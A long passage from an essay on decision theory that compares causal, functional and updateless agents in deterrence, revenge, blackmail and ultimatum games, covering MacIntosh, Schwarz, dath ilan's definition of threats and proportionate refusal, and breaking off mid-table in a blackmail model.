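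An attacker might instead do something nobody foresaw, such as flooding the defender's country with forged money. A machine that detects explosions would not respond. The FDT defender has never considered forgery either, but she doesn't need a prepared plan. She chooses the response to this input that would have been best as a policy, which may well be retaliation if the forger's decision depended on how he expected her to respond. The vengeful defender retaliates if the forgery makes her want revenge. She wants revenge just as much if the forger acted on impulse, without considering her response, whereas an FDT defender who knows this does not retaliate.

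Some attackers want retaliation. Consider a small armed group that gains recruits whenever its enemy overreacts. It attacks half of the defenders who would retaliate and only a tenth of those who would not. The FDT defender would now lose 50% × 120 = 60 on average with a policy of retaliating and 10 with a policy of letting the attack pass, so she lets it pass. The vengeful CDT defender retaliates, because once the attack has happened she again compares −90 for retaliating with −100 for letting it pass.

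| Situation | CDT agent who wants revenge | CDT agent with a machine | FDT agent who dislikes retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker weighed her likely response | Retaliates | Machine retaliates | Retaliates |
| A fanatic she can recognise | Retaliates | Machine retaliates | Lets it pass |
| A new kind of attack, by someone who predicted her | Retaliates | Machine does nothing | Retaliates |
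| A provocation meant to draw retaliation | Retaliates | Machine retaliates | Lets it pass |

A fourth defender wants revenge as much as the first one does, but she follows FDT. Against the armed group, she expects to lose 50% × 90 = 45 if her policy is to retaliate and 10 if it is to let the attack pass, so she does nothing, although she would enjoy striking back. Against the fanatic, she retaliates, because she gains more from revenge than she loses by it and her policy doesn't affect whether he attacks. An FDT agent may therefore forgo revenge she wants or take revenge she dislikes. Her desire for revenge is separate from her decision theory, and we need to know both to predict what she will do.

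### Can behaviour reveal the motive?

In the ordinary case, a single act of retaliation reveals almost nothing about the defender's motives, since all of these defenders do the same thing. People still try to infer motives from details such as timing. *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* (McDermott et al., 2017) suggests that the rival powers would probably have accepted Austria-Hungary's invasion of Serbia in 1914 as an outraged response if it had come straight after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Because Austria-Hungary waited six weeks, the invasion looked like a calculated attempt to change the balance of power. The claim about what the powers would have accepted is guesswork, but people commonly infer calculation from delay.

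An observer would learn more by watching a defender in all four situations in the table, but this would not settle the matter, because one can always describe an FDT agent as a CDT agent with unusual tastes. That agent might want to retaliate against exactly those attackers whom a policy of retaliating deters, and have no desire to harm anyone else. If utilities can depend on acts and their histories as well as their results, some utility function will fit any consistent pattern of responses.

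Simplicity is a reason to prefer one description over the other. Suppose an agent refuses to pay the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail, pays the driver who rescued her from the desert, takes one box in Newcomb's problem and retaliates only where retaliation deters. One decision rule explains all four choices, while a CDT agent would need four separate tastes that happened to produce them. If a human retaliates but does none of the other things, the simpler guess is that she wants revenge.

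An attacker may not care whether his target would retaliate because she desires revenge or because she follows a rule, since for an ordinary attack he only needs to know what she would do. But if he is planning something she has never faced before, he also needs to know why, because he can't tell from her past responses how far her desire or her rule extends.

### MacIntosh: change what you want

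The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks a rational defender should turn herself into something like the vengeful defender. In *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), he argues that Gauthier and his critics wrongly treated her preferences as fixed. They asked which intentions and acts are rational given those preferences, when they should have asked which preferences she should have.

He reaches this view after trying and failing to defend Gauthier's 1984 position against a difficulty raised by Mark Vorobej. Suppose that it is rational to act on whatever disposition it is best to have. The best disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but after the attack, when the defender has yet to act, the best disposition is not to. Gauthier needs the defender to act on the earlier disposition, but nothing in his theory explains why the defender should.

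MacIntosh argues that a defender who couldn't undo her disposition would not be choosing to retaliate when the time came. This is his answer to the possible objection that the disposition is irreversible, like a doomsday machine inside her head. He compares her to someone who puts slow poison in a man's soup and repents too late to save him. The poisoner killed freely and rationally, but was no longer choosing to kill once the man had drunk the soup.

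A change of preferences avoids this problem. The defender at first wants as little harm as possible. She notices that she can expect less harm if she comes to want to retaliate if attacked, so replacing her preferences is best by her current ones. From then on she wants as little harm as possible unless someone attacks, in which case she most wants to retaliate. CDT therefore recommends retaliation if the attack comes. She has no reason to change back, because she no longer has the preference that would have given her one. At every stage she has done what was best by the preferences she had at that stage.

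David Lewis and Kavka had considered something similar and rejected it, arguing that everything else the defender wants might outweigh a new desire for revenge. They are right about a weak desire. If revenge is worth only 15 to her, retaliating is worth −105 and holding back −100, so she holds back. MacIntosh replies that she must revise her whole ranking, not just add a desire, so that after an attack she ranks retaliation above everything else.

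A person can satisfy a preference by giving it up. In a starker example from MacIntosh, someone will give you a thing you badly want only if you come to badly want not to have it. He distinguishes getting what you prefer from enjoying it. A man who leaves his fortune to his family prefers an outcome that he will not be there to enjoy, and it is not irrational for him to make a will. Similarly, the defender can bring about what she originally wanted, a world with less harm in it, by ceasing to want it unconditionally.

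The proposal explains how a defender could retaliate without acting against her preferences, but it is less clear how she would acquire the new preferences. In a later manuscript, *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh begins with a pill or a hypnotist that changes a person's desires. A follower of CDT can accept both taking the pill, which is best by her old desires, and retaliating, which is best by her new ones. He then claims that a fully rational agent would need no pill. Her desires would change by themselves once she saw the advantage, just as her beliefs change when she sees new evidence, or as she comes to want the means to something she already wants.

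Neither comparison is convincing. Evidence shows that a belief is likely to be true, but the advantage of wanting revenge doesn't show that revenge is worth having. MacIntosh can reply that, on the Humean view he assumes, desires have no counterpart to truth, so they can be judged only by their usefulness. But the comparison with means then works against him, because a desire for a means normally disappears when the means stops serving its end. If the defender wants to retaliate as a means of avoiding harm, her desire should disappear once deterrence has failed, which is when she needs it.

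A change in her preferences works by changing what the attacker expects, so, like any other precommitment, it comes too late if he is relying on old information about her.

### A desire fitted to the attackers who can be deterred

The 1991 version of the new preference sets no limit on what the defender would give up to retaliate. Because she ranks retaliation above everything else after an attack, she would retaliate against the fanatic even if she lost 20,000 by doing so. MacIntosh later narrows the preference so that it requires retaliation only against attackers whom her intention could have influenced to some degree. If she learns that nothing she intended could have made the attack less likely, she no longer wants to retaliate.

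This brings MacIntosh's defender close to the FDT defender in the table, but they can still disagree. In the earlier example, 40 of the 50 attackers would have stayed away from a retaliator, and the other ten ignore what defenders do. A retaliator who is attacked therefore knows that her attacker is one of the ten, and by his condition she no longer wants to retaliate. The other 40 can foresee this, so they attack as well. But then four in five attackers are people she could have influenced, so she has reason to want retaliation again, and the 40 stay away again. Her preference never settles. The FDT defender retaliates throughout, because she would have observed the same thing whichever attacker had come.

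The trouble comes from the mixture of attackers. If the intention to retaliate lowered every attacker's chance of striking from 50% to 10%, they would all be open to influence and the MacIntosh defender would retaliate. She could also deal with the mixture by wanting to retaliate against anyone she can't distinguish from an attacker she could have deterred. She would then agree with the FDT defender, but to find out that this preference was the right one to adopt, she would have to do the same calculation as the FDT defender.

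### Penalties are safer than rewards

An agent can make a simpler change to his values even if he can only make things worse for himself. Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, imagines someone who can lower any part of his utility function but can't raise it again. He might make a promise that he would hate to break, or build a robot that zaps him if he gives in. Pruss shows that this ability lets even an agent who follows CDT protect himself from a blackmailer who predicts him well.

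The same power would protect the defender. Before any attack, she lowers the value of letting one pass from −100 to −130, so she then prefers retaliating, at −120. She would now like to restore the original −100, but she cannot raise any value. She could make herself hold back by lowering the value of retaliating to −140, but that would leave her with −130 instead of −120, so she keeps her new values.

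The arithmetic is the same as in Schelling's contract with a forfeit of 30, except that there is no third party she could pay to cancel it. A penalty also avoids the danger of an excessive taste for revenge. Peace is still worth 0 to her and both other outcomes are worse, so she never has a reason to welcome an attack, however large she makes the penalty. Pruss models commitments as penalties for a related reason. If keeping one's word earned a bonus, people would have a reason to promise to do things they were going to do anyway, such as eating breakfast.

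### Should a designer supply motives instead of a new theory?

If changing what an agent wants can make her retaliate, she may not need FDT to do so. Schwarz argues this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He agrees that people who refuse blackmail or cooperate with their copies often do well, and that evolution might have favoured them. But he points out that adjusting people's utility functions can produce the same behaviour. Someone with enough pride would rather ruin himself and his blackmailer than pay. Schwarz adds that CDT agents "with a vengeful streak" also rarely face blackmail.

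Schwarz's main example involves concern for others rather than vengefulness. Two prisoners who are copies of each other each get one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Under CDT, a prisoner who cares only about herself confesses. A prisoner who cares equally about her copy considers their total years in prison. If the copy stays silent, the total is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the copy confesses, the total is ten years either way. Staying silent is therefore never worse by her values. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others.

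He acknowledges that his agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a problem he thinks practically never arises. He also grants that in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT.

The proposal works well in the deterrence game. The desire for revenge only has to be worth a little more than 20. A designer can also install it from the beginning, which deals with attackers who rely on old information. In retro-blackmail, the CDT trader failed because it could only change itself after the researcher had obtained its code. If its designer had written pride into the original code, the researcher would have found it there.

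How much the desire for revenge hurts a defender depends on how often it makes her retaliate when she would do better not to. Suppose that she can recognise the ten attackers who ignore her policy. An FDT defender does not retaliate against them and loses 10 on average. A vengeful CDT defender retaliates and loses 12 by the designer's measure, which excludes any pleasure she gets from retaliating. The extra loss is small given how simple the desire is. It is much larger against the armed group that wants a reaction, where the vengeful defender loses 60 on average and the FDT defender loses 10.

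FDT's choices are harder to reproduce with a motive in blackmail cases. In Mechanical Blackmail, a CDT agent would have to value her pride at more than $999,000 to accept a loss of $1,000,000 when she could pay $1,000. With that much pride, she would also refuse a blackmailer who writes to everyone and has no idea how she would respond, whereas an FDT agent would pay him.

A designer can respond by making the desire for revenge more selective, so that the agent takes revenge on people who could have known better but not on people who hope to provoke it. But the designer has to think of each exception beforehand, whereas an FDT agent is meant to work out the exceptions herself as they come up. To do so, she needs to know which of other people's decisions depend on her own, and there is no general method for finding out. A designer who can install a crude desire for revenge today may therefore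 reasonably prefer it to a theory that nobody can yet fully apply.

This does not settle what the reluctant defender should do, because she has no desire for revenge, was never given a sense of pride, and has already been attacked. On Schwarz's view, she should not retaliate. His proposal weakens the argument that FDT must be right because retaliators prosper, since vengeful CDT agents can prosper too, but it is not an argument that FDT's recommendation is wrong in her case.

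### Is updatelessness itself a value?

One could also draw the boundary between values and decision theory elsewhere and count updatelessness as a value. An ordinary agent stops caring about a possibility when she learns that it is not real, while an updateless agent gives it the same weight as before. In counterfactual mugging, the updateless agent hands over $100, and her only gain is a better result in the case where the coin landed the other way. This looks much like caring about what happens in that case.

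This reading allows the concern to have a strength. In the example with 50 attackers, there are four possibilities in which a policy of retaliating prevents an attack for every one in which the attack comes anyway. Retaliating costs the defender 20 in the possibility that turned out to be real, and it goes with a saving of 100 in each of the other four. Write *w* for how much she cares about an unrealised possibility compared with the real one. She should retaliate when

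*w* × 400 > 20, which means *w* > 1/20.

UDT corresponds to *w* = 1, and an agent who updates in the usual way has *w* = 0. Even a defender with *w* = 0.1, who cares a tenth as much about outcomes that could have happened as about the actual one, would retaliate.

Reading updatelessness as a value helps explain why the two neighbours responded differently to identical attacks on Monday, though they seemed to share all their values. One had become updateless on Sunday, and the other did so on Tuesday. On this reading their values differ, because only the first cares, after the attack, about the possibility that Monday would have been peaceful.

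It also changes the dispute about whether retaliation is rational. If an agent's concern for unrealised possibilities is just one of her values, a critic can find it strange but can't call her irrational for acting on it. Likewise, a follower of UDT can't say that an agent without that concern makes a mistake by letting the attack pass. This is a serious concession for both sides, since each claims to describe how anyone should choose, whatever she wants.

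The reading also covers only half of what the FDT defender does. However much a CDT defender cares about the unrealised possibilities, she won't retaliate, because nothing she does now *causes* anything to happen in them. To see retaliation as a benefit there, she must also think of herself as setting the output that the attacker forecast, which is a view about what depends on her choice.

### Human revenge

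The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank argued in the late 1980s that emotions can serve as precommitments. If everyone knows that a woman will angrily pursue anyone who cheats her, even when this harms her, she is safer than a calmer person and needs no contract. Frank stressed that her anger protects her only if others can detect it and it is hard to fake.

The psychologists McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013) propose in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* that the desire for revenge evolved because it deterred people from doing harm. A person who imposes a large harm for a small gain shows how little he values the victim's welfare. Retaliation teaches him, and anyone watching, that harming this victim isn't worth it. They say that enjoyment of revenge can't be the whole explanation, because the enjoyment also needs explaining. They reject the old idea that the desire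 for revenge is a kind of illness, although they cite estimates that it plays a part in 10% to 20% of homicides worldwide and 61% of school shootings.

On this account the avenger simply wants revenge, while natural selection did something that resembles comparing policies. It favoured people with the desire if they did better on average, counting the occasions when revenge gained them nothing. Some details also fit what a sensible policy would require. People respond less to accidental harm, which is no evidence of how much the other person values them. McCullough and colleagues also propose a system for forgiveness, which holds revenge back when the relationship is valuable and further exploitation is unlikely.

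But the benefit they describe comes from how the aggressor and the onlookers behave later, and a CDT agent can retaliate for that reason too. The evidence therefore supports the view that revenge was a useful disposition in small communities where people met again, but it has little bearing on a single encounter that nobody sees. Revenge in such a case may be a by-product of a desire that evolved under other conditions.

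McDermott and colleagues apply the evolutionary account to nuclear war. Classical deterrence theorists struggled to explain why anyone would believe in a second strike that could gain nothing. McDermott and colleagues answer that everyone recognises the desire for revenge in themselves and expects it in others. They think revenge deters best when people seek it for its own sake, without calculating whether it will deter. On their account, devices such as the Soviet "Dead Hand" are almost redundant.

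They distinguish revenge from negative reciprocity, a measured response that comes from anger and aims to change the other side's behaviour. Revenge in their sense comes from hatred, tends to be out of proportion, and aims at suffering or destruction. McCullough and colleagues use "revenge" for both. Avengers also tend to blame a whole group for what one member did. Revenge of this kind is a poor match for what FDT would recommend, since a defender should retaliate no more than deterrence requires, and only against people who had some part in the decision.

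Their article reviews existing research and reports no new data, and no state has ever had to decide whether to launch a second strike. That "few doubt" a second strike would happen is some evidence of what attackers expect, which deterrence depends on, but much weaker evidence of what a leader would do. They also mention studies in which most people felt worse after retaliating, so even those who want revenge may not enjoy it. They concede that the desire for revenge fails to deter terrorists whom nobody can find, and may then only prolong the conflict.

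### An experiment on threats

A laboratory game very similar to the deterrence game gives more direct evidence. *Credible Threats*, a draft paper by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), reports 16 sessions with 294 participants, who played 20 rounds for money and changed partners between rounds. In one version, the first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or grab. If she grabs, the second player can accept, leaving $17 for her and $3 for himself, or punish, leaving both with nothing. Grabbing always cost the second player $10, and punishing cost him between $1 and $5. Half of the rounds used a variant in which the first player had to grab twice. In half of the sessions, the second player could send a message before the first player's final move.

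A player who cared only about his own money would never punish under CDT. Without messages, second players punished about 30% of the time. In the simpler form of the game, the rate was 65% when punishing cost $1 and 8% when it cost $5. This looks like a desire that competes with other desires, and unlike MacIntosh's ranking of retaliation above everything else. (The cheaper punishment also took more from the grabber, $19 instead of $15, which may explain part of the difference.)

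These players were probably not following FDT. The first player knew nothing about the particular stranger she was facing, so her forecast could depend on his decision only if many other people's decisions were linked to his. Concern for the future is a slightly better explanation. A session had at most ten pairs, so over 20 rounds some people must have met again, and a punisher might have gained a little by teaching the others to share. But the simplest explanation is that he was angry and wanted to punish.

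Dufwenberg and colleagues model that anger using a player's frustration, which is the gap between the payoff he expected and the best he can still get. His utility is his own money minus θ × frustration × the other player's money, where θ measures how easily he becomes aggressive. In the version above, if the second player thought the first would share, he expected $13. After she grabs, he can get at most $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting gives him a utility of 3 − θ × 10 × 17 and punishing gives him 0, so he punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he had expected her to grab, he would feel no frustration and would take the $3.

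So the same person with the same temper may punish or not, depending on what he expected beforehand. This kind of anger has something in common with updatelessness, because an expectation still influences him after events have proved it wrong. But it follows a different rule, since he gets angriest at an unexpected attack, even if the attacker gave no thought to his response, and may stay calm after one he saw coming, even when a policy of retaliating would have prevented it.

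The theory also implies that issuing a threat can make it credible. A player who has threatened to punish expects the other to share, so he is more frustrated if she grabs. Data from the simpler game are consistent with this. First players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message. When they grabbed, second players punished 43% of the time if they had sent a threat and 18% if they had sent something else.

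However, the players chose their own messages, so those who threatened may have already meant to punish. Comparing sessions with and without messages is more reliable. Allowing messages raised the rate of sharing from 41% to 58% and left the rate of punishment at 30%, though in the simpler game it raised the second players' own stated probability of punishing from 38% to 45%.

The rate of grabbing was about 54% after other messages and 34% after threats, and each grab cost the second player $10. If the threats caused this whole difference, then by the retaliation inequality, a policy of always carrying them out would have been worthwhile as long as punishing a grab cost less than about $5.70. It never cost more than $5. Yet more than half of the players who had made a threat and then faced a grab took the money instead of punishing.

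## What separates a threat from a fair refusal?

An FDT agent refuses to pay the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail, and supporters of the theory often generalise this into a rule that ideal agents ignore threats. This rule creates a problem for deterrence. In the deterrence game, the defender's policy is to harm anyone who attacks her, even though this leaves her 20 worse off. That policy is a threat, so an ideal attacker should ignore it. If every attacker does, the policy prevents no attacks, and under FDT she should not retaliate.

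The blackmailer could make the same complaint about his victim. She would rather lose $1,000,000 than pay $1,000, although her refusal ruins him too, and her policy is meant to change what he does. Standard game theory doesn't distinguish between them. As Dufwenberg and colleagues point out, it rules out "non-credible threats", choices that a player would have no interest in carrying out. Both the victim's refusal and the defender's retaliation fit this description.

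### Would anyone threaten a rock?

The people of dath ilan, an imaginary civilisation in Yudkowsky's fiction, have worked out how ideal agents bargain, and they use "threat" in a narrower sense. A threat is an act that would leave the threatener worse off and that he plans only because he expects the target to respond. If he would do it anyway because it benefits him, telling the target about it is only a warning. Ideal agents heed warnings and ignore threats, so nobody has a reason to threaten them.

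Yudkowsky defends this with a version of the prisoners' dilemma, in a passage that *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) reproduces. Besides cooperating or defecting, either player can press a third button, Nuke, which leaves both with −100. Each can read the other's program. One player might threaten to press Nuke unless the other cooperates, while planning to defect himself. But he would have no reason to set up this threat against a rock, which can't respond to it. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent gains nothing from being able to respond to such threats, though she does gain from being able to respond to offers that benefit both sides. (The post that quotes him objects that a bully might nuke the occasional rock to stop his other victims from imitating it.)

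By this definition, a mortgage lender who writes to a borrower that he will repossess her house if she stops paying is giving a warning. He would rather have the house than a borrower who doesn't pay, whether or not the letter changes her behaviour. If she ignored him on principle, she would lose her home. The same letter would be a threat if the house were worth less than the cost of repossessing it and the lender would take it only to keep his other borrowers paying.

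A buyer who tells his supplier to cut prices by 5% or lose his business could be giving a warning or making a threat. If he has found a cheaper supplier, it is a warning, and the supplier should be glad to hear it. If he is bluffing and hopes he won't have to leave, it is a threat, and the supplier would be better off if he couldn't receive messages, because the buyer would then have no reason to bluff.

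Criminal punishment is a harder case. The government of dath ilan imposes only those penalties that it would have reason to impose after a crime even if they deterred no one. Exiling a murderer qualifies because it keeps him away from possible victims. Crucifying people who don't pay their taxes, as a harsher state in the same fiction does, doesn't qualify because it raises money only if other people pay out of fear.

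Most real punishment both protects and deters. Prison keeps a burglar out of people's houses and discourages other burglars. If the state holds him at its own expense for a year after he has stopped being dangerous, it is carrying out a threat for that year. One defender of the dath ilani view concluded that punishment meant only to deter would not work on smarter people. A critic replied that the state has an interest in making examples, so a smart person who ignored its threats would still go to jail. The defender answered that a society of smart people would overthrow a government that treated them unfairly. That may be so, but this answer relies on fairness, and the definition of a threat included only costs and expected responses.

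The definition has an uncomfortable implication for a farming family when bandits demand half of its wheat. If the bandits would profit from killing the family and taking all the wheat, their demand isn't a threat, and the family should hand over half. If they would lose more in a fight than the wheat is worth, the demand is a threat, and the family should refuse. All bandits therefore have a reason to act as if they would profit from killing, and the family has to guess whether they would, without any help from the advice to ignore threats.

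The defender who promises to strike back fares worst. Her policy is a threat because retaliating costs her 20 and would be pointless against an attacker who couldn't foresee it. The people of dath ilan don't seem to accept this conclusion. Readers of the fiction recall a passage in which someone robbed of a shirt would spend more than its value to track down the thief. If ideal agents behave this way and expect thieves to take notice, then cost and motive aren't enough to make something a threat.

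### The default outcome

An obvious difference is that the defender only wants the attacker to leave her alone, and if he does, he is no worse off than if they had never met. A blackmail victim who complies is $1,000 worse off than if she had never met the blackmailer. This comparison measures harm against a default outcome, which is what would have happened without the encounter.

Vladimir Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* questions the baseline, or default, that people use to tell blackmail from trade. They ordinarily call something blackmail when both of the victim's options are worse than the default, and trade when both options are better. But by the time the victim chooses, the blackmailer has already made his demand and the default is impossible. Suppose you must either pay a man $1,000 or lose your car. He might be a mechanic offering to repair the brakes, or he might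 have put a bomb under the seat, and your options have the same payoffs in both cases. Nesov observed that without a default, leaving someone unharmed looks like generosity, "a charitable gift of not blowing up your car".

Nesov suspected that people's minds work out by some unknown method that they should refuse, and that people experience this verdict as recognising blackmail. If he is right, the advice not to give in to blackmail is little help, because people can apply it only once they know when to refuse.

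Others in the discussion tried to supply the missing baseline. "Doing nothing" is a poor baseline, because someone who will pull a drowning child out of a pond only for $1,000 seems to be committing extortion, although the child would drown if he did nothing. The baseline there seems to be what he *ought* to do. But people can disagree about what each side owes, so when firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public.

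One participant suggested asking what the other party would have done if he had thought you couldn't respond to incentives. The stranger's demand is blackmail if he is kind and would have saved the child for nothing, and trade if he doesn't care about children and would have walked past. This is nearly the same test as Yudkowsky's rock, and it has the same weakness as the advice about bandits. As its proposer noticed, it would give people a reason to become more sadistic so that their threats would pass for offers.

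Another participant tried to define blackmail purely by payoffs. Roughly, a blackmailer announces that he will do something bad for both parties unless the other party does what he wants, and both would rather she complied than that he carried out the threat. Someone pointed out that punishing a criminal fits this definition. So does retaliating in the deterrence game. The proposer then suggested reserving "blackmail" for threats that social conventions don't legitimise, and a third participant remarked that this at least explained "default" in terms of "social conventions".

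Nesov's best guess was that a blackmail victim refuses in order to make her situation less likely to arise, whereas a trader wants more offers. A critic replied that this description also fits blackmailers, since a nuclear blackmailer who carries out his threat accepts a loss to make defiance less likely. Nesov answered that the blackmailer could have chosen not to blackmail anyone, while the victim could only affect how probable the demand was. The defender is like the victim in this respect, because she can only make attacks less likely, while the attacker could have chosen not to attack. This distinction doesn't help with the firefighters, since either side could have avoided the strike by settling.

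### How much may one demand?

The ultimatum game is a useful test because its default is clear. A proposer suggests how to split $10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. By backward induction, she should accept $1 because it is better than nothing. A proposer who expects her to reason this way therefore offers $1.

An updateless responder can do better with a policy of refusing anything below $5. A proposer who predicts this offers $5. But the responder's decision theory gives her no reason not to demand more. According to *Ultimatum game*, an online article on the problem, an updateless responder who faces a CDT or EDT proposer should refuse anything below $9. The proposer simulates her, sees that she would refuse any lower offer, and offers $9. The article describes the outcome as less straightforward when both players are updateless.

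Refusing $4 and refusing $8 work the same way, since in both cases the responder gives up money to influence a proposer who predicts her. If the first is a fair refusal and the second is extortion, the reason can only be how much she demands. This suggests a different test, based on what the other party gets when he responds to a policy in the way that is best for him. If he still gets his fair share, the policy is a fair refusal, and if he gets less, it is an unfair demand.

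| Policy | Does it make sense only if the target responds? | Does a target who complies get less than a fair share? |
|---|---|---|
| Lender repossesses a house worth having | No | No |
| State exiles a murderer | No | No |
| State jails a harmless thief to deter others | Yes | No |
| Murderous bandits demand wheat | No | Yes |
| Blackmailer demands $1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Responder refuses less than $5 | Yes | No |
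| Responder refuses less than $9 | Yes | Yes |
| Defender retaliates against attacks | Yes | No |

Under the fairness test, an ideal attacker can ignore policies like the blackmailer's and still respect policies like the defender's, so deterrence still works. But the test requires a standard of fairness, which FDT and UDT don't provide. The standard can also be abused. Someone who thinks a fair share depends on bargaining power could claim that a family unable to fight deserves no wheat, in which case the bandits would pass the test.

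### Proportionate refusal

A responder who insists on fairness by refusing every offer below $5 gets nothing when a proposer offers $4, even if the proposer honestly believes that he has earned $6. Yudkowsky's fiction contains a gentler rule, which one can call proportionate refusal. The responder accepts some unfair offers at random, just seldom enough that the proposer can't expect to gain by making them.

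Write *F* for the proposer's fair share and *K* for what he would keep under his own offer. When *K* is more than *F*, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below

*F* / *K*.

He then gets *K* with slightly less than that probability, so he averages slightly less than *F*. An offer of $4 would leave him $6, so she accepts it with a probability just under 5/6. At 83%, he averages $4.98 and would have done better to offer $5. She averages $3.32, whereas she would have received nothing under the strict policy.

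| Offer | Proposer would keep | She accepts with probability just under | Her average gain is just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83.3% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71.4% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 62.5% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 55.6% | $0.56 |

The margin below *F* / *K* should grow a little as the offers get worse, so that greedier proposers always do slightly worse. But the responder doesn't try to wipe out the proposer's gains. In the story, older children teach the rule to younger ones, and an adult steps in to repeat that it isn't about hitting back harder when someone hits harder. A proposer who makes an honest mistake loses only a few cents on average.

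Proportionate refusal also works in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, both get −100. If only one swerves, she gets −1 and the other driver gets 5, and if both swerve they get 0. A fair arrangement would be to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 2 to each of them on average. Suppose one driver instead commits himself to driving straight on. If the other swerves 97% of the time, he gets

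97% × 5 − 3% × 100 = 4.85 − 3 = 1.85.

That is less than 2, so he would have done better to toss the coin. Aggression would be the better choice for him only if she swerved more than 97.1% of the time.

She averages −3.97 against him, far better than the −100 she would get by never swerving but worse than the −1 she would get by always swerving. So proportionate refusal still includes a small amount of something like committed revenge. Three times in a hundred she drives into a crash she could have avoided, because a policy of avoiding every crash would invite aggression. Compared with the coin toss, his stubbornness lowers his own payoff by only 0.15 and hers by almost 6. The rule therefore relies on him caring about small differences in his own payoff and not caring at all about hers.

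### Proportionate retaliation

By the same reasoning, the probability that the defender retaliates must exceed the attacker's gain divided by his loss from retaliation. If he gains 10 from an attack and would lose 50 from retaliation, she needs to retaliate against slightly more than 20% of attacks.

If she retaliates 21% of the time, she loses an average of 104.2 per attack, compared with 120 if she always retaliates. The difference is greater if she sometimes mistakes a false alarm for an attack. In the earlier example with a 5% false alarm rate, retaliating against 21% of alarms instead of all of them cuts her expected loss from 58 to about 20, because she starts only about a fifth as many mistaken wars. This assumes that attackers still strike only 10% of the time.

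This kind of proportion bases the punishment on the attacker's gain of 10, whereas an eye for an eye would base it on his victim's loss of 100. If he gained 60 and she could take only 50 from him, even certain retaliation wouldn't deter him. If she can scale her response, a certain punishment of 10.5 would deter him just as well as a 21% chance of 50, so randomising is mainly useful when the only punishment available is a large one.

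Courts end up with something similar without rolling dice, because the police don't catch everyone. If they catch one thief in five, stealing $1,000 is profitable on average unless the penalty costs the thief more than $5,000. Such a penalty may serve only to deter, which would make it a threat in the dath ilani sense. But someone who obeys the law against theft keeps everything he owns, so he has no complaint under the fairness test. A tax is more disputable, because a taxpayer who complies loses money, and whether he gets less than his fair share depends on what the government gives him in return.

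### What the rule needs in order to work

Randomised retaliation works only if the attacker believes the defender is really randomising. When she lets an attack pass, he can't tell whether chance decided it or she lost her nerve. If she retaliates 21% of the time, she would have to let 13 attacks in a row pass before the chance of such a run fell below 5%. She could tie her response to a public lottery draw, which anyone could check. But when the draw calls for retaliation, she still has to choose between −120 and −100. A CDT defender would ignore the lottery, so randomising makes revenge less frequent but still requires a commitment to it.

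Commenters in *Probabilistic Negotiation* see a related danger in the ultimatum game. A proposer knows that offering $4 will get him nothing under a strict policy, but under proportionate refusal it usually gets him $6. If he is optimistic and thinks the responder will accept 90% of the time, he expects $5.40, which is more than the $5 from an even split, so he makes the unfair offer. The commenters also point out that proportionate refusal can't induce a rational proposer to offer more than a strict policy would, and that people in ultimatum experiments normally meet once and can't talk beforehand. A responder who can't explain her rule may refuse $4 one time in six without influencing what anyone offers.

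Refusals must also be final. Suppose the proposer can make another offer after a refusal, and the responder judges each offer separately. He opens with $1, which she accepts about 56% of the time, and offers $5 if she refuses. He averages about $7.20, well above his fair $5. She can prevent this by ignoring later offers, but then she misses good deals when he has an honest reason to come back, such as losing his other buyer. Repetition is less of a problem for the defender, because each further attack has its own 21% chance of retaliation, which makes it a bad bet.

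A player who misjudges the other side's payoffs may refuse or retaliate too rarely to deter aggression. In Chicken, suppose that winning is worth 6 to the aggressor instead of 5. If she still swerves 97% of the time, he averages 2.82, more than the 2.5 he would now get from the coin toss. An attacker who gains 12 comes out 1.5 ahead on average if the defender retaliates 21% of the time. If she knows only that his gain is between 5 and 15, she must retaliate more than 30% of the time to be sure of deterring him. Aggressors therefore have a reason to claim that they gain little from aggression and dread punishment, since a defender who believed them would punish them less often. Some supporters of the rule advise her to refuse outright if she knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, but in Chicken that could make a crash certain.

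Disagreement about what is fair is harder to guard against. In the story, the children play repeatedly and reject fewer offers as their ideas of fairness converge. Among strangers, a responder who lowers her idea of a fair share whenever a deal falls through teaches proposers to be stubborn. If neither side changes its idea of fairness, they keep losing one deal in six over a $1 difference. Real negotiations involve more than one number, and the risk of refusal compounds. A treaty that requires agreement on ten separate points, each with a one in six chance of refusal, would succeed only 16% of the time.

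States in conflict may disagree about which of them is the attacker. If two countries claim the same border province, each can regard sending in its own troops as recovering its territory and the other's response as aggression. Each can then calculate a proportionate punishment from a different default, and treat the other's punishment as a new attack that calls for further punishment.

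## What happens when both sides commit themselves?

A commitment to refuse or to retaliate protects an agent only if the other side responds to it. But a blackmailer can also follow FDT or UDT, compare policies before he meets anyone, and conclude that he should commit to his threat.

### The Baron and the Countess

Yudkowsky presented a model of this problem at a workshop, and Stuart Armstrong wrote it up in *The Blackmail Equation* (2010). In the model, Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair. If he reveals it, they each lose 100. If she pays him to keep quiet, she loses 10 and he gains 10. The Baron's payoff comes first in each cell.

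| | She pays | She doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| He reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| He stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

If the Baron could decide freely after she had moved, he would never reveal the affair, because silence is 100 better for him whatever she has done. He therefore needs to bind himself to a tactic, which is a rule for how he will respond to each of her moves. He has four to choose from:

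| Tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
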